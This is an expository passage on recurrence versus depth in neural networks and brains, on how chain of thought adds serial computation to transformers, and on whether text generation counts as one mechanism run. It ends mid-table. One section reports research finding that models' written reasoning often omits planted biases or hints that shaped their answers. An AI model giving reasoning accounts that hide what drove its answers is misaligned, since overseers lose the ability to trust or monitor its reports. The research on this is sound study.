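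Even the first sweep may not be a single pass. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, showed 1,000 images to two monkeys with electrodes in V1, V4 and IT. They found two periods when activity in V4 helped predict later activity in IT, beyond what IT's own past could predict. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity at about 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at about 120 milliseconds.

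The two predictions also differed in content. The earlier one resembled the early layers of an 18-layer image network, and the later one resembled its late layers. Because one brain area matched different layers at different times, pairing each area with a single layer would be a mistake. These predictions are correlational, as Anthes and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't prove that V4 caused the activity in IT.

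They also tested whether the order of activity within IT carries information. A small recurrent network that received 20 successive snapshots of IT activity classified images into 100 categories with 42.5% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 30% when they shuffled the order of the snapshots, and to about 25% when they replaced the snapshots with an average. This shows that the sequence contains useful information, but not that the rest of the brain uses it.

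### Unrolling and the equivalence with recurrence

Although these findings suggest a difference between brains and feedforward networks, adding layers seems to have some of the same effects as making extra passes through the same layers. Kar and colleagues also found that networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late IT responses better than networks with eight. So did CORnet, a recurrent network with only four layers. CORnet's first passes matched earlier IT activity better, and its third and fourth passes matched later activity better.

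Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, had already offered an explanation. They were puzzled that residual networks could have as many as 1,202 layers when the ventral stream has only about half a dozen areas. Their answer was that each area can act many times. Take a recurrent system that repeatedly adds an update K to its state:

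$$h_t = h_{t-1} + K(h_{t-1})$$

Unrolling this system for 100 time steps gives a residual network with 100 layers, all with the same weights. The two compute the same function, as long as the recurrent system receives its input only at the start. If new input arrived at step 50, the unrolled network would also need to take input at layer 50.

An ordinary residual network has different weights in every layer, so the exact equivalence doesn't apply to it. Liao and Poggio describe such a network as a system whose rule changes with time. This description is mathematically correct, but it fits any stack of layers of the same width, even one whose layers have nothing in common, so it doesn't show that the network is recurrent in any interesting sense.

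They also made a bolder conjecture, that very deep networks work well mainly because they approximate recurrent computations. In support, they showed that residual networks kept most of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all the time steps shared weights. But CIFAR-10 is a fairly easy test, and Sander and colleagues later found that a network with shared weights was less accurate than an ordinary one on ImageNet. Even with shared weights, the parts that acted at different time steps differed slightly. These networks rescale their states using averages from the training images, and performance suffered unless each time step had its own averages.

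Unrolling a network doesn't determine how long each step lasts. Liao and Poggio estimate that each step corresponds to 20 to 50 milliseconds in the brain, while Kietzmann and colleagues set the delay between successive areas in their models at 10 milliseconds. Ten steps could therefore represent anywhere from 100 to 500 milliseconds. Both figures come from knowledge about neurons, and the same network would give the same output whichever was used.

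### Why a mechanist cares which part acts

Someone interested only in the function a system computes can treat the recurrent system and its unrolled copy as the same, but a mechanist can't, because the two have different parts. The unrolled network replaces one part that acts repeatedly with many parts that each act once.

This affects what happens when someone changes a part. Suppose a part doubles a number and the starting number is 1. Using the part three times gives 8, and so does passing the number through three separate doubling parts.

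| Change | One part used three times | Three parts used once each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Make one part triple the number instead | 27 | 12 |
| Disable one part, so that it passes the number on unchanged | 1 | 4 |
| Continue for one more step | 16 | Requires a fourth part |

Mechanists explain a phenomenon partly by saying what would happen if its parts were different, and that would differ between the two systems. By Woodward's definition, one can in principle change each part of a mechanism independently. One can change the three doubling parts this way, but not the three uses of a single part. Kietzmann and colleagues changed parts of their recurrent networks by gradually switching off the sideways or downward connections. Each connection operates at many time steps, so weakening it affected all of those steps together.

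The difference also matters for predicting behavior. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, trained a recurrent image network and an unrolled version with the same graph of computations but separate weights for each step. The recurrent network had 28.9 million weights and the unrolled one 212.7 million. Both could give an answer at several points, and the researchers counted how many steps each took to reach a confident answer. They compared these counts with the reaction times of 20 people who judged whether the objects in 96 images were animate.

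The unrolled network recognized objects better, but the recurrent one better predicted which images took people longer. The two networks had the same dependency order and serial length, so neither property can explain the difference. Reusing the same weights evidently made the sequence of steps more like the human one. But the comparison isn't a pure test of the mechanist's point, because the networks learned different weights in training and no longer computed the same function. The "reaction times" of both networks were also counts of steps, which the researchers could correlate with human reaction times without knowing how long a step took.

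Whether one part acts repeatedly can depend on the level of description. A single chip may compute all 24 layers of a transformer with the same circuits, loading new weights for each layer. At the hardware level, one part acts 24 times, but at the network level there are 24 parts that each act once, because someone can change the weights of layer 5 without changing those of layer 6. The network description is the relevant one for explaining what the layers contribute to an answer. Some language models, however, use the same set of weights at every step, so changing that set changes every step. These models are better described as recurrent, with one part acting repeatedly, even if a diagram shows a tall stack of layers.

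The two cases also differ in whether an intervention has to be timed. To disturb only the second step of a recurrent system, a researcher has to intervene at the right moment, because the same part also carries out the other steps. Backward masking depends on this, since a mask that appears 200 milliseconds too late misses the processing it is supposed to disrupt. In a stack with separate weights, the second step has its own location, so a researcher can change layer 2 before the computation begins.

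## Counting the serial steps that chain of thought adds

A transformer generating text is partly a stack of separate layers and partly a recurrent system, because each layer acts once in a forward pass but the whole stack runs again for every new token. In an 80-layer model, the longest chain of dependent layer computations in one pass has 80 steps. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the last one can depend on a chain of up to 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 steps.

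The chain can grow this long only because each sampled token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A path that stays within the model's internal states rises one layer with every step, so it ends after 80 steps. The key-value cache does not remove this limit, because only layer 40 at later positions can use what the cache stores for layer 40.

The same 1,000 tokens take only 80 steps if a user pastes them in. For a similar reason, checking a calculation can take fewer serial steps than producing it. Someone who adds 4, 5 and 8 to 3 has to find 7 before 12 and 12 before 20, but a checker who sees 3, 7, 12, 20 can test all three additions at once.

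### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. To them, an 80-layer transformer has a fixed depth, because it has 80 layers whether the input has ten tokens or ten million. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit in the class TC0 can compute any forward pass of such a transformer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) build on this result in *Ceiling of a Task* to ask what a trained model can do without its chain of thought.

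A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that work on zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. Circuits in TC0 can also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate may read any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. But the longest path through the circuit must stay below a fixed limit, no matter how long the input is.

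A circuit with majority gates can count without going through its input one item at a time. For example, it can determine whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. For every number k, a majority gate with some of its inputs set to constants tests whether the list has at least k ones. The next gates check, for each odd k, whether the list has at least k ones but not k + 1, and a final OR gate combines the answers. A longer list needs more gates but no more levels.

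Attention computes weighted sums over the positions in a text, and TC0 circuits can also add many numbers in a fixed number of levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted about log₂ n steps for a sum of n numbers because each gate read only two inputs. The proof about TC0 also assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

Keeping track of rearrangements seems to be harder. Take the letters ABC and two instructions, "swap the first two" and "move the first to the end". Following them in that order gives BAC and then ACB, while the opposite order gives BCA and then CBA. A sum is aggregative in Wimsatt's sense because its terms can be added in any order, but the result of a list of rearrangements depends on their order. Sensitivity to order alone doesn't put a problem beyond TC0, though. TC0 circuits can combine any number of rearrangements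 of four objects, and the apparent difficulty begins with five.

Even for five objects, a computer can take fewer steps than there are rearrangements by combining the rearrangements in pairs, as it can with a product of matrices. This takes seven rounds for 128 rearrangements and eight for 256. A network whose depth grew with the logarithm of the input length could therefore solve the problem, because doubling the input would require only a fixed number of extra layers.

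Small transformers seem to find partly parallel methods of this kind. He and colleagues trained some to combine rearrangements of five objects without writing anything down, and measured how many each model could combine correctly. The limit was about 8 for two layers, 30 for four and 110 for eight. If each layer had applied one rearrangement, the eight-layer model would have stopped at 8.

### What written intermediate results add

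A model that writes down the current arrangement after every instruction has much less to do in each pass, because it only has to combine the latest arrangement with the next instruction. The number of passes grows with the length of the problem, but the depth of each pass stays the same.

Li, Liu and colleagues generalized this idea in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). According to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), they showed that a fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit can, if its chain of thought has more steps than the circuit has gates. For example, the model could write the value of one gate per token. On each pass, it would look up the values of the gate's inputs in the text so far and compute the gate's output.

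A transformer with a chain of polynomial length can therefore solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input length, because circuits of polynomial size can solve all such problems. It can't go beyond polynomial time, because each pass takes polynomial time and there are only polynomially many passes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal also studied how intermediate tokens extend what transformers can compute. Theorems of this kind show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that training will find them.

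Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on four problems. One was modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum and which a fixed-depth transformer can do in parallel. The other three seem to need many steps in a row:

- combining rearrangements of five objects
- squaring a number repeatedly and keeping the remainder each time
- working out the output of a circuit from a description of its gates

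They compared models that wrote a chain of thought with models that gave only the answer. A third group received the intermediate results as extra targets during training but didn't write them out as a chain. On the three serial problems, the models with a chain of thought always did better than both other groups, and the difference was largest for models with few layers. The third group also trained on the intermediate results, so the advantage of the chain can't come only from a more informative training signal.

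He and colleagues found the same contrast with a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Four-layer models that wrote every intermediate arrangement solved lists of up to 128 rearrangements perfectly. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.67% expected from guessing. Without a chain, two-layer models failed on lists of 16 or more rearrangements and four-layer models on lists of 64 or more, though an eight-layer model still got 88.6% right at 64.

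Some failures in the same experiments must have another cause. He and colleagues trained models to write only some of the intermediate arrangements, at regular intervals, and none did better than guessing. Yet a four-layer model with no chain could track about 30 rearrangements, so four layers were enough to bridge short gaps. Training probably failed to find the solution. Similarly, models without a chain reached only 25% at length 128 on a different set of rearrangements that TC0 circuits can combine perfectly. A model's failure without written steps therefore doesn't prove that a problem needs them.

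### Which of these limits are proved

The claim that no fixed-depth transformer can combine arbitrarily many rearrangements of five objects depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1. NC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates read two inputs each and whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Combining the rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1, and a proof that TC0 circuits can't do it would also prove the conjecture. For circuit evaluation, the corresponding conjecture is that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

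Both conjectures appear to be unproved as of December 2026, although AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory this year. In October, OpenAI proved, among other results, that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which limits what circuits made of additions and multiplications can compute efficiently. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result is a major step but provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, since circuits restricted to algebra could be much weaker than ordinary ones.

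The better-known question of whether P equals NP was also open on December 3. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow explains that proving P does not equal NP would require ruling out every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of neural network weights.

Widely held conjectures can also turn out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be the same, a forward pass of some fixed depth might be able to combine any number of rearrangements.

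Some limits don't depend on these conjectures. If a transformer's numerical precision stays fixed as the input grows, its forward passes fall within AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't determine whether a long list of bits has an odd number of ones. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* also describes an argument by Lijie Chen and colleagues (2024) based on how much information the positions in a transformer can exchange. They found that a sequential task becomes exponentially harder once it has more steps than the model has layers, and that a chain of thought can remove this difficulty.

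Most of these results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show where an 80-layer model with a particular context length will fail. For short problems, 80 layers may be more than enough.

### Extra computation without extra serial steps

Filler tokens add computation without adding serial steps. Putting 1,000 dots between a question and its answer makes an 80-layer model perform 80,000 more layer computations, but the model can process all the dots in parallel, so the longest serial chain still has 80 steps.

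The chain is no longer even if the model writes the dots itself. The program then has to run 1,000 passes one after another, which takes much more clock time. But if the next token will be a dot whatever the top layer computes, the dot carries no result from one pass to the next. A researcher could change the top layer's state during any of these passes without affecting the later ones. (The model might pass on a little information by choosing when to stop writing dots.)

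Extra positions can still help when a problem has parts that a model can work on in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found that small transformers learned to use filler tokens only when the training data included chains of thought whose steps could be done in parallel. Models trained instead on chains whose steps depended on the particular problem did not learn to use filler, and their accuracy with it stayed at the baseline for problems of length 12 and 14.

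Developers can also train a model with pause tokens, which give it extra positions before it has to answer. Goyal and colleagues found improvements across a range of benchmarks when models saw pause tokens from the start of pretraining, but mixed results when the tokens appeared only in fine-tuning (summarized in Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026, *Reading Between the Dots*).

Early commercial language models gained nothing when researchers replaced their chains of thought with dots. Newer ones benefit from such filler, even without special training. Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 …") raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three facts in succession. Brauer and colleagues then tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without letting them write out any reasoning.

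| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find the last letter of a place or element described indirectly | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of simple equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The content of the filler hardly mattered. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet helped about equally, though scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because a position can't attend to later ones, so the model can't use dots before a question to work on it.

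The equations don't contradict the idea that filler helps only with parallel work, even though each equation uses the result of the one before. The chain has only about four calculations, which can easily fit within the dozens of layers in these models. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the intermediate values appeared. With filler, the values were spread across the dots but appeared at successively higher layers, in the same order as in a single pass without filler. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give the model more positions across which to do its usual computation.

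Brauer and colleagues also showed that the model uses what it computes at the dots. They took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the key-value cache at the dots from one problem into the other. The answer changed in 35% of cases and became the other problem's answer in 6%, so the copying disrupted the calculation more often than it cleanly replaced it.

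Another experiment gives more direct evidence that a model can run out of layers. Biran and colleagues, whose work Brauer and colleagues summarize, studied questions in which a model has to identify one thing before it can look up a fact about it. The model identified the first thing in its early layers and looked up the fact in later ones. When the researchers copied a state from a late layer back into an early one, the model corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers. This gave the model another chance to use its middle layers on a result that had arrived too late. A written token can give the model the same chance without this intervention.

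### Serial steps between readable tokens

Opaque serial depth counts only the longest stretch of computation between readable tokens. For an ordinary transformer, it is limited to a single forward pass, however many tokens the model generates. For an 80-layer model, the table applies the rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues give for different designs, counting each layer as one step.

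| What the model does | Longest chain overall | Longest chain between readable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens | 80 | 80 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens | 80,000 | 80 |
| Runs its layers four times for each token and writes 1,000 tokens | 320,000 | 320 |
| Reads 1,000 tokens with layers that each pass a state on to the next position | About 1,080 | About 1,080 |
| Feeds its top state back in 1,000 times without writing anything | 80,000 | 80,000 |

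The recurrent design in the fourth row has a chain of only about 1,080 steps because a path can go up through the layers or along the text but never back down. If a path can also return from the top layer to the bottom, as in the last row, the chain's length depends on the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens, instead of their sum.

Elementary operations give a more exact count than layers. For a standard transformer with L layers, a state of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the opaque depth as

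$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 80 layers, a state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80 steps, while doubling the number of layers adds 6,880. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

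A large count doesn't always mean a lot of reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth for its number of layers because it contains long sequences of very small calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw in their measure. They also count text that training has garbled as readable, as long as the model first learned to predict human-understandable material and its tokens haven't been given a new kind of content. The measure therefore can't be used to establish whether the text describes what the model is doing.

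### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

The most common mistake in counting these steps is to assume that a model used all the steps available to it. A model that writes 1,000 tokens has up to 80,000 serial steps, but it might have reached the answer in the first pass and used the rest of the text to justify it, or restated the question for 900 tokens and calculated for 100.

To test whether models need their chains of thought, He and colleagues let open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish reasoning about math problems, replaced or altered the reasoning, and then made the models answer immediately. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, though the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. On the harder AIME 2024 contest, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points.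 Most of the correct answers in these tests therefore depended on what the models had written.

The researchers also kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024 and recorded how often that part already contained the answer.

| Share of the reasoning kept | Correct answers | Problems where the kept part contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
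| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The two columns of results rise together, which suggests that the final pass mainly reads off an answer the model has already written. The results also count against the idea that the model usually states its answer at the start and then justifies it, because keeping a quarter of the text would then have been enough for most problems.

Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The researchers shuffled them only after the model had finished writing, so this doesn't show that the order of the reasoning was unimportant. An answer can depend on a long series of steps and still be easy to find in a disordered record of them. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the reasoning. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order, but the models may also have failed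 because they had never seen such text.

A drop in accuracy doesn't measure how many serial steps a model used, either. In a test by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were given the problem of the 60 rearrangements in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With only four rotations, the largest model got 62% right using its full chain of thought, but no model exceeded 3% without one. Without it, they did equally badly on sets of rotations that TC0 circuits can combine, and four rotations can hardly require more serial steps than dozens of layers provide. The models evidently needed chain of thought for some reason other than a lack of depth, perhaps because they had never learned to do the task internally.

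Other experiments found that chains of thought leave out things that influenced the answer. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention a bias the researchers had planted in the prompt. Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints and found that, in many settings, reasoning models mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some others. These findings are compatible with the results on math problems, because a chain of thought can contain calculations the model needs while omitting another reason for its answer.

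To find out which written steps a model uses later, a researcher would have to change an intermediate result while the model is still writing and let it continue. If the model wrote 12 and the researcher changed it to 13, later results that used this number should change too. If they stayed the same, the model might have computed them another way or corrected the error. Removing the whole chain after it is written can't distinguish a sequence of 50 dependent calculations from one useful calculation and 49 that the answer didn't need.

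## Deciding whether text generation is one mechanism run or many

When a language model writes a 1,000-token answer, one could count one long run of a mechanism or 1,000 short ones. If each forward pass is a complete run, only the layers can be the mechanism's stages, and the order of the tokens is not part of its organization. If the whole answer is one run, the forward passes are stages too, and text generation has a temporal organization that depth alone doesn't supply.

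Mechanists draw a mechanism's boundaries according to the phenomenon it explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon and includes whatever is relevant to that phenomenon. Machamer and colleagues also distinguish mechanisms by their functions and by how they start and finish. Whether text generation is one run or many therefore depends on what someone wants to explain.

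| What someone wants to explain | Start | End | Forward passes | What the mechanism includes besides the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why "rabbit" is a likely next word | The text so far | The probabilities for the next token | 1 | Nothing |
| Why the second line of a poem rhymes with the first | The first line | The last word of the second line | About 8 | The program that picks tokens and adds them to the text |
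| Why the model solved a math problem | The problem | The answer | Hundreds or thousands | The same program, and any outside tools the model uses |

By this rule, a whole conversation is usually not a single run. If a user asks for a poem and then for help with a math problem, the poem may have no bearing on the solution, even though the weights and the earlier text are still there.

One pass through the network can be both a complete run of a mechanism and a stage in a longer run, because mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. In an example from Machamer and colleagues, the opening of a sodium channel is part of how a nerve cell loses its charge, which is part of how the cell signals to its neighbor.

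But naming a longer phenomenon doesn't guarantee that a single run of a mechanism produces it. A particular sequence of 1,000 die rolls can be treated as one phenomenon, but 1,000 separate throws produce it, because no throw affects the next. Forward passes are stages of one run only if they have productive continuity, meaning that earlier passes help bring about later ones.

### Repeated cycles in protein synthesis

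A cell makes a protein by repeating one short cycle. First, a ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, attaches to a strand of messenger RNA and finds the place to start. In each cycle, a transfer RNA molecule that matches the next three bases of the strand brings an amino acid, one of the protein's building blocks. The ribosome joins the amino acid to the growing chain and moves along three bases. When it reaches a stop codon, a group of three bases that normally matches no transfer RNA, it releases the finished chain.

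Building a chain of 300 amino acids takes about 300 nearly identical cycles, but biologists regard them as stages of one process because they want to explain how one protein is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly allows the same part to repeat the same activity at different stages of a mechanism. Generating an answer can therefore count as one run, even though the network repeats the same activity for every token.

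A language model's passes depend on one another more than the ribosome's cycles do. Each token the model writes affects its probabilities for the next, whereas the ribosome adds amino acids in an order that messenger RNA fixes in advance.

The history of this discovery also shows the danger of explaining only the repeated step. Machamer and colleagues describe a diagram of protein synthesis that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik published in 1953. It showed where the cell makes proteins and where the energy comes from, but no activity that could order the amino acids. An account of a single forward pass could similarly explain how the model computes each word's probability but not how the words of a line come to fit together.

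### The case for many runs

The main argument for counting many runs is that nothing has to survive from one pass to the next except the text. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, writes one step of generation as

$$s_{t+1} = \Pi_T\big(s_t \circ w_{t+1}\big).$$

Here s_t is the text at step t, w_{t+1} is the new token, and ∘ means appending. Π_T keeps only the last T tokens if the text has become too long for the model. The probabilities for the new token depend only on s_t, not on whether the model, another model or a person wrote that text. Such a process is called a Markov chain. Pakniyat criticizes researchers for conflating it with the process that runs through the layers. A pass through the layers is deterministic and has a fixed number of steps, whereas generation involves chance and can go on indefinitely.

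A process can be a single run even if its present state contains everything relevant to its future. In Goldbeter's equations for the fruit fly's circadian clock, for example, the current amounts of RNA and protein determine all the later ones. If this were enough to divide a process into separate runs, the clock would start a new run at every instant.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give another reason to count text generation as many runs. They distinguish a language model, which returns probabilities for one next token, from a system, which uses the model to produce text. They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of the model, so by their definition the field explains nothing longer than a single forward pass.

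But Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this limit as a historical accident, and they expect explanations of the model alone to fall short for some systems that run it in a loop. Tool use is another example. When a model calls an outside tool, generation pauses until the program adds the tool's result to the text. If a solution depends on a number from a calculator, an explanation of the solution has to include the calculator.

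### Whether the cache is part of the mechanism

In practice, later passes read the key-value cache as well as the text. If one run requires internal states to persist between passes, the cache seems to supply them, except for the top layer's output, which *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) points out is not cached. The objection is that the cache only saves computation, because a program could delete it and recompute everything from the text. If the three-layer model continues "The channel" with "opens" and "and" and then predicts one more token, it performs 12 layer computations with a cache and 27 without one (6 on the first pass, 9 on the second and 12 on the third). *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that the computation attention needs for each new token grows with the length of the text if the program keeps a cache, and with the square of the length if it doesn't.

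Pakniyat proves that both methods give the same states, because later tokens can't alter earlier positions. On real chips, the states match only approximately. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compares the two methods using 16-bit numbers, which are so coarse that the order of additions can change the result. In this format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. The two methods add numbers in different orders, and they consistently produced different text. But this difference is a poor reason to count the cache as part of the mechanism, since any other change in the order of additions could have the same effect.

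A better reason is that the two methods respond differently when someone changes a state. Suppose a program reads the number 7, squares it and writes the result one digit at a time. On its first pass, it computes 49 and writes 4. On the next pass, it can either read the 9 from a stored 49 or square 7 again. Both methods output 49. But if a researcher changes the 49 to 48 at the end of the first pass, the program that stored it writes 8 next, while the one that squares 7 again still writes 9.

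It therefore helps to separate the states from their storage. Both programs need the 49 to write the 9, so it is an intermediate result in both. Storing it is one way to make it available. Similarly, the states at earlier positions belong to the mechanism that produces a line of text, whether the program stores or rebuilds them. Storage matters for explaining how the software works or predicting how long an intervention's effects will last.

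A program can't always rebuild the cached states from the text the model can still read, though. Suppose a model can read 1,000 tokens and the text reaches 1,001. If the program drops the first token but keeps the rest of the cache, the remaining states can still carry information about the dropped token, because the model computed them while that token was available. Recomputing from the remaining text would give different states, so the cache carries information between passes that the remaining text does not.

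A shared cache doesn't make two answers part of the same run. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that a service may reuse the stored states for a prompt when another request begins the same way. Two users can then receive different answers that draw on the same states. Likewise, several ribosomes can work along one strand of messenger RNA at the same time, each making its own protein.

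### Whether models prepare for later tokens

The case for one run would be stronger if earlier passes did work specifically for later ones, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* The program that squares 7 pre-caches, because its first pass needs only the 4 but computes the whole 49. Under the alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

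To separate preparing states for later tokens from merely reading earlier states, researchers changed how models learn. Ordinary training adjusts what a model computes at token 5 partly to reduce its errors at token 20, because the model can read token 5's states when it reaches token 20. Myopic training adjusts what the model computes at each token only to reduce the error at that token. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but its training never rewards it for preparing them.

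Wu and colleagues first tried an artificial task in which preparation helps a great deal. The model receives a series of random numbers, and at some points it has to give the sum of sin(10x) for the last ten numbers x. A two-layer model can compute each sine as the number arrives and add the sines up later. Models with ordinary training learned to do this. Their error was below 0.1, adjusted for how often the task asked for the sum. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, while a model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26.

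The result was very different for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 from scratch and got a perplexity of about 27 with ordinary training and 30 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a perplexity of about 206. Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, which is what training minimizes, preparation accounts for only about 6% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. But among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, preparation mattered more in the larger ones. Today's leading models are much larger still, so the GPT-2 figure may not apply to them.

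Information about future tokens is also weak evidence of preparation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) predicted tokens up to five places ahead from the internal states of Gemma 2. The features most attributable to pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that helped predict the next token. How far ahead the information reaches seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also encoded much later steps.

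Breadcrumbs are enough for productive continuity, because later passes use what earlier ones leave behind. Pre-caching, in which a pass does computation that serves only a later token, adds a reason to group the passes together. If functions help determine where one mechanism ends and another begins, that computation has its function within the longer run.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes are a good test of preparation because the last word of a line has to fit a word that came much earlier. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, explains that features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

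Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the features for the planned rhyme and activated those for a different word. The new line contained that word in 70% of 25 poems. The intervention worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their method missed some features.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that planning has to work in two directions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also leads the model to choose earlier words that fit the planned word. For example, Qwen-3 14B tends to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because features for "accountant" are already active. The smallest Qwen-3 models always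 wrote "a" in such cases.

In couplets, the Qwen-3 models planned forward but showed little backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, and the larger models adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from the lines the models had written with and without this change, and steered the models toward the new rhyme again. The models were no more likely to produce it after lines written with the change than after lines written without it. They seem to write most of a line without preparing for its ending, then attend back to the first line for the right sound.

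*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive. It reports that steering altered both forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two studies used different interventions, so it remains unclear how common backward planning is.

Models also differ in which earlier state they use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied states from one poem into another with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the line break produced the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying that state had almost no effect, even though a simple classifier could predict the upcoming rhyme from it. Those two models kept using the state at the rhyming word in the first line.

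Jacopin reported a partial replication of Lindsey and colleagues' result in two small models, but corrected it in July 2026. Interventions in these models had no effect at the line break and worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the model continued the text. The results are therefore weaker evidence of planning across many tokens.

These disagreements matter less for counting runs, because a state from before the second line began helps determine how that line ends, whether the model uses the state at the line break or at the first rhyming word. Dividing the line into eight unrelated runs would leave this connection out. Someone explaining only why "rabbit" was likely can treat the earlier states as set-up conditions, but explaining why the line rhymes requires including how those states arose.

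The planning experiments support treating the writing of a rhymed line as one run, with the forward passes as its stages. A solution in which each calculation uses earlier results can also be treated as one run. A model that writes a list of random digits is closer to someone throwing a die many times, even if it writes just as many tokens. The experiments don't show that a program has to store anything, because without a cache it would rebuild the same plan on every pass.

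### When words don't arrive in order

In autoregressive generation, the order of the passes is also the order of the words, but this is not necessarily so in diffusion language models. A common type starts with a row of blanks. On each pass, the network proposes a word for every blank, and the program keeps some of the proposals, often the most probable, and leaves the other blanks for later passes. The table shows how such a model might write "The channel opens and".

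| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
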